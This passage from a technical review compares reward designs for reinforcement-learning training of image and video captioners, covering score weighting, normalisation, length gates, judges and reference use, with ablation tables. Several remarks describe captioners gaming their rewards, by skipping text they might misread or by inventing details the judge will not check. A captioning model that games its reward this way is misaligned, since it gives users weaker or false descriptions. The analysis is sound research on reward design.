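Completeness is the share of questions that a small model answers correctly from the caption alone. Four different models write the questions, to reduce any one model's influence, and each training step uses five questions per image. Correctness is measured by splitting the caption into at most five claims and having another model score each against the image from 0 to 1.

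Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05, which by this formula puts 95% of the weight on correctness. They say they chose this value because hallucinations are rare. In GRPO, however, a score's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. Suppose that across the captions of one image, the standard deviation is 0.3 for completeness but 0.02 for correctness, because most claims are true. After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.015 and 0.019, so the two scores have a similar influence. A developer therefore can't tell from the weights alone which error a reward penalizes more.

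The table shows results on charts from ChartQA and images containing text from OCRBench. "Answers" is the score when a model answers questions using the caption, and "correctness" is the score on the hallucination test.

| Reward | ChartQA answers | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench answers | OCRBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
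| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Training on correctness alone lowered scores by almost ten points on questions about text in images. A captioner can avoid misreading a sign by not quoting it, which would explain the drop. The same reward caused no such drop on questions about charts. Rewarding correctness and completeness together gave the best answers on both sets, better than rewarding completeness alone.

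The gain in accuracy over the base model was small. Averaged over nine sets of images, the hallucination score rose only from 70.2 to 70.6, while the score for answers rose from 50.1 to 52.8. One reason may be that correctness is judged by Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model from which training started, which probably can't recognise many of the captioner's errors.

### Scores with different spreads

Instead of choosing weights to offset different spreads, Ye and colleagues normalise precision (*p*), recall (*r*) and writing quality (*q*) separately. For their image captioner, the advantage of caption *i* is

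$$A_i = w_p \frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)} + w_r \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + w_q \frac{q_i - \text{mean}(q)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

where each *w* is a weight. A second normalisation over the whole training batch follows. Ye and colleagues also control length with a gate: the writing score becomes zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference.

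They tested the design by removing one part at a time and weighting the remaining scores equally. No run trained on one score alone.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Scores added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No precision score | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
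| No recall score | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No writing score | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No length gate | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |

Adding the scores before normalising left the captioner worse than before training. Ye and colleagues say this happened because the sum hid differences between captions with equal or close totals. One score may also have varied much more than the others and dominated the total. Simple sums worked for CuRe and OwlCap, neither of which includes a writing score, so separate normalisation isn't always necessary. It is most useful when the scores have very different spreads and the developer doesn't want to tune the weights by hand.

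Removing the writing score also disables the gate, which may be why captions became so long. With the writing score but no gate, caption length fell to 81. The writing judge marks down overloaded sentences and unnecessary detail, and high precision is easier to reach in a short caption, so the writing and precision scores probably both favored shorter captions.

An upper length limit alone did not help. When Ye and colleagues allowed any length up to three times the reference, caption length averaged 80 and DCScore was 39.4, almost the same as with no gate. The lower limit prevented the collapse. It may also explain why removing the recall score did so little damage, since a captioner that must write a reasonable amount has to describe something.

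They also tried a penalty that grows steadily as length moves outside the permitted range. DCScore was 52.7, as good as with the gate, but average caption length was only 90 and CaptionQA was 72.7, against 75.3 in the matching run with the gate. Raising the gate's upper limit from two to three times the reference lengthened captions from 203 to 313 and improved DCScore by two points, but CapArena fell from −19.0 to −62.7. Smaller differences in CapArena deserve little weight, because what appears to be the same setting scored −12.0 in one comparison and −19.0 in another.

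A small weight on precision was enough. With the other two weights at 0.3, raising the precision weight from 0 to 0.1 lifted DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, and further increases, up to 0.4, added at most two points. The definition of a correct claim mattered more. It included a rule that a person must be able to point to what the claim describes, and without that rule DCScore fell to 39.2 and CaptionQA to 63.5. In one example, a captioner trained without the rule filled much of its description of three stone blocks with remarks about balance, harmony and the beauty of nature.

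### The reference as a guide to what to check

The reward in Lu and colleagues' *VCap* uses the reference mainly to help the judge find possible errors. The judge looks for facts in the reference that the caption omits and for claims in the caption that contradict the reference, then checks each suspected error against the image or video. A mistake in the reference therefore shouldn't lower the score of a caption that gets the same fact right. The reward also doesn't penalize a caption for adding a true detail that the reference neither includes nor contradicts.

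Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a strong captioner. They imagine that an image contains *N* facts and that the reference mentions a random *m* of them. If the caption has *c* correct facts and *e* false ones, two probabilities follow from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

$$P_{\text{complete}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1} \frac{c-i}{N-i} \qquad P_{\text{correct}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

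The first probability is the chance that the caption includes everything in the reference. The second is the chance that none of the caption's false claims concerns something the reference mentions. With 20 facts in the image, five in the reference, and a caption with 15 correct facts and two false claims, the probabilities are 0.19 and 0.55. With ten facts in the reference, they fall to 0.02 and 0.24. Whatever the size of the reference, both reach 1 only when the caption includes all 20 facts and makes no false claims. A weaker reference should therefore slow training without changing its goal.

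These formulas are an analysis of the reward, which is actually calculated as a weighted sum of the judge's scores for correctness, completeness and writing. The analysis also depends on the reference being a random sample of the facts, but real references nearly always mention the woman and the cup and almost never mention what is on the windowsill. A captioner could learn to invent things on the windowsill, because the reference would not prompt the judge to look there.

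Lu and colleagues tested the idea by training one captioner, using it to write new references, and then training again from the original model. On DecapBench, recall rose from 58.8 to 60.9 between the two rounds. They describe the improvement as consistent on every measure, but precision on the same benchmark fell from 87.8 to 86.4.

For video, the judge also scores a description of one randomly chosen segment against a reference for that segment, because it can miss brief events when it judges a long video as a whole. On VCapsBench, the trained captioner's text led to 72.2 right answers per 100 questions, up from 63.3 for the original model, while wrong answers rose from 8.5 to 11.4. That is about three more right answers for each additional wrong one, compared with about eleven for CuRe from the original model to the end of training. The captioners and test conditions were different, so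 these ratios don't show which reward is better, but the VCapsBench results show that training with a reward that scores both kinds of error can still produce more inventions.

In a human evaluation on 500 images, Lu and colleagues compared the reward's preference between each pair of models' captions with the ranking from human annotators. The two agreed 61.1% of the time on average. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random choice, but they count ties as agreement, which would raise the figure for random choice as well. The reward is therefore only modestly reliable at picking the better of two captions.

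The captions in that evaluation averaged 1,511 words, compared with 497 for Seed 2.0 Pro. Annotators confirmed only slightly fewer omissions in the longer captions than in Seed's (4,137 against 4,289), and more false claims (494 against 442). The only part of the reward that favours concise text is the writing score, which has a weight of 0.01.

### Choices for a developer

The five rewards differ in their evidence, their treatment of true extras and their control of length.

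| | Evidence against a false claim | True claim outside the reference | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Video | Half credit | Upper limit on claims |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reference text | Counts as an error | None |
| Tang and colleagues | Image | Full credit for correctness | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Image | Full credit for precision | Lower and upper limits on tokens |
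| Lu and colleagues | Reference, then image or video | No penalty | Slight, through the writing score |

The safest evidence to use is both the reference and the video. If the budget allows only one, results on images favour the reference. When Lu and colleagues removed the image from their judge, recall on DecapBench fell from 58.8 to 56.5 and precision from 87.8 to 86.9. Removing the reference lowered both more. That result depends on good references, and nobody has repeated the comparison on video, where references leave out more.

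Credit for true details missing from the reference should depend on what the captions are for. Half credit suits a developer who trusts that the reference covers what matters. Full credit makes more sense for search or training data, where an unexpected detail may be useful, but the reward then needs another way to discourage trivia, such as Ye and colleagues' rule about pointing. Giving no credit is hard to justify unless the references are nearly complete.

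Before choosing weights, a developer can score a few hundred groups of captions from the fine-tuned model and measure how much each score varies within a group. This shows which score will dominate at the start of training. The variation will change as the captioner improves, so the developer needs to either repeat the measurement or normalise each score separately.

The right length control depends on whether the other scores favor longer or shorter captions. A reward that gives strong credit for recall needs a maximum length, and one that puts more weight on precision or polished writing needs a minimum. CuRe's penalty counts claims, so it doesn't discourage wordy sentences that add no claims. A token limit counts every word but may cut useful detail from a busy clip. Both kinds of limit depend on the length of the reference, so a short reference for a complicated video will restrict how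 much the captioner can describe.

Judging can take a lot of compute. CuRe scored 64,000 captions in one pass through its 8,000 videos, and each caption needed at least three calls to a model with 235 billion parameters. Training took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Gao and colleagues say this is why they couldn't test more verifiers or repeat their runs. OwlCap's text-only judge needed only two of the eight GPUs in each machine.

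A stronger judge isn't always worth the money. Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 as the judge for two captioners. For the 3-billion-parameter captioner, DCScore stayed at 50.8 and CaptionQA rose by less than a point. For the 7-billion-parameter captioner, CaptionQA rose from 79.1 to 81.1 and CapArena from 28.5 to 41.7. A better captioner probably makes subtler mistakes that a weak judge can't detect.

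A developer could also save money by matching claims to the reference first and sending only the unmatched ones to the video verifier. However, any invented detail that appears in both the caption and the reference would then earn full credit.
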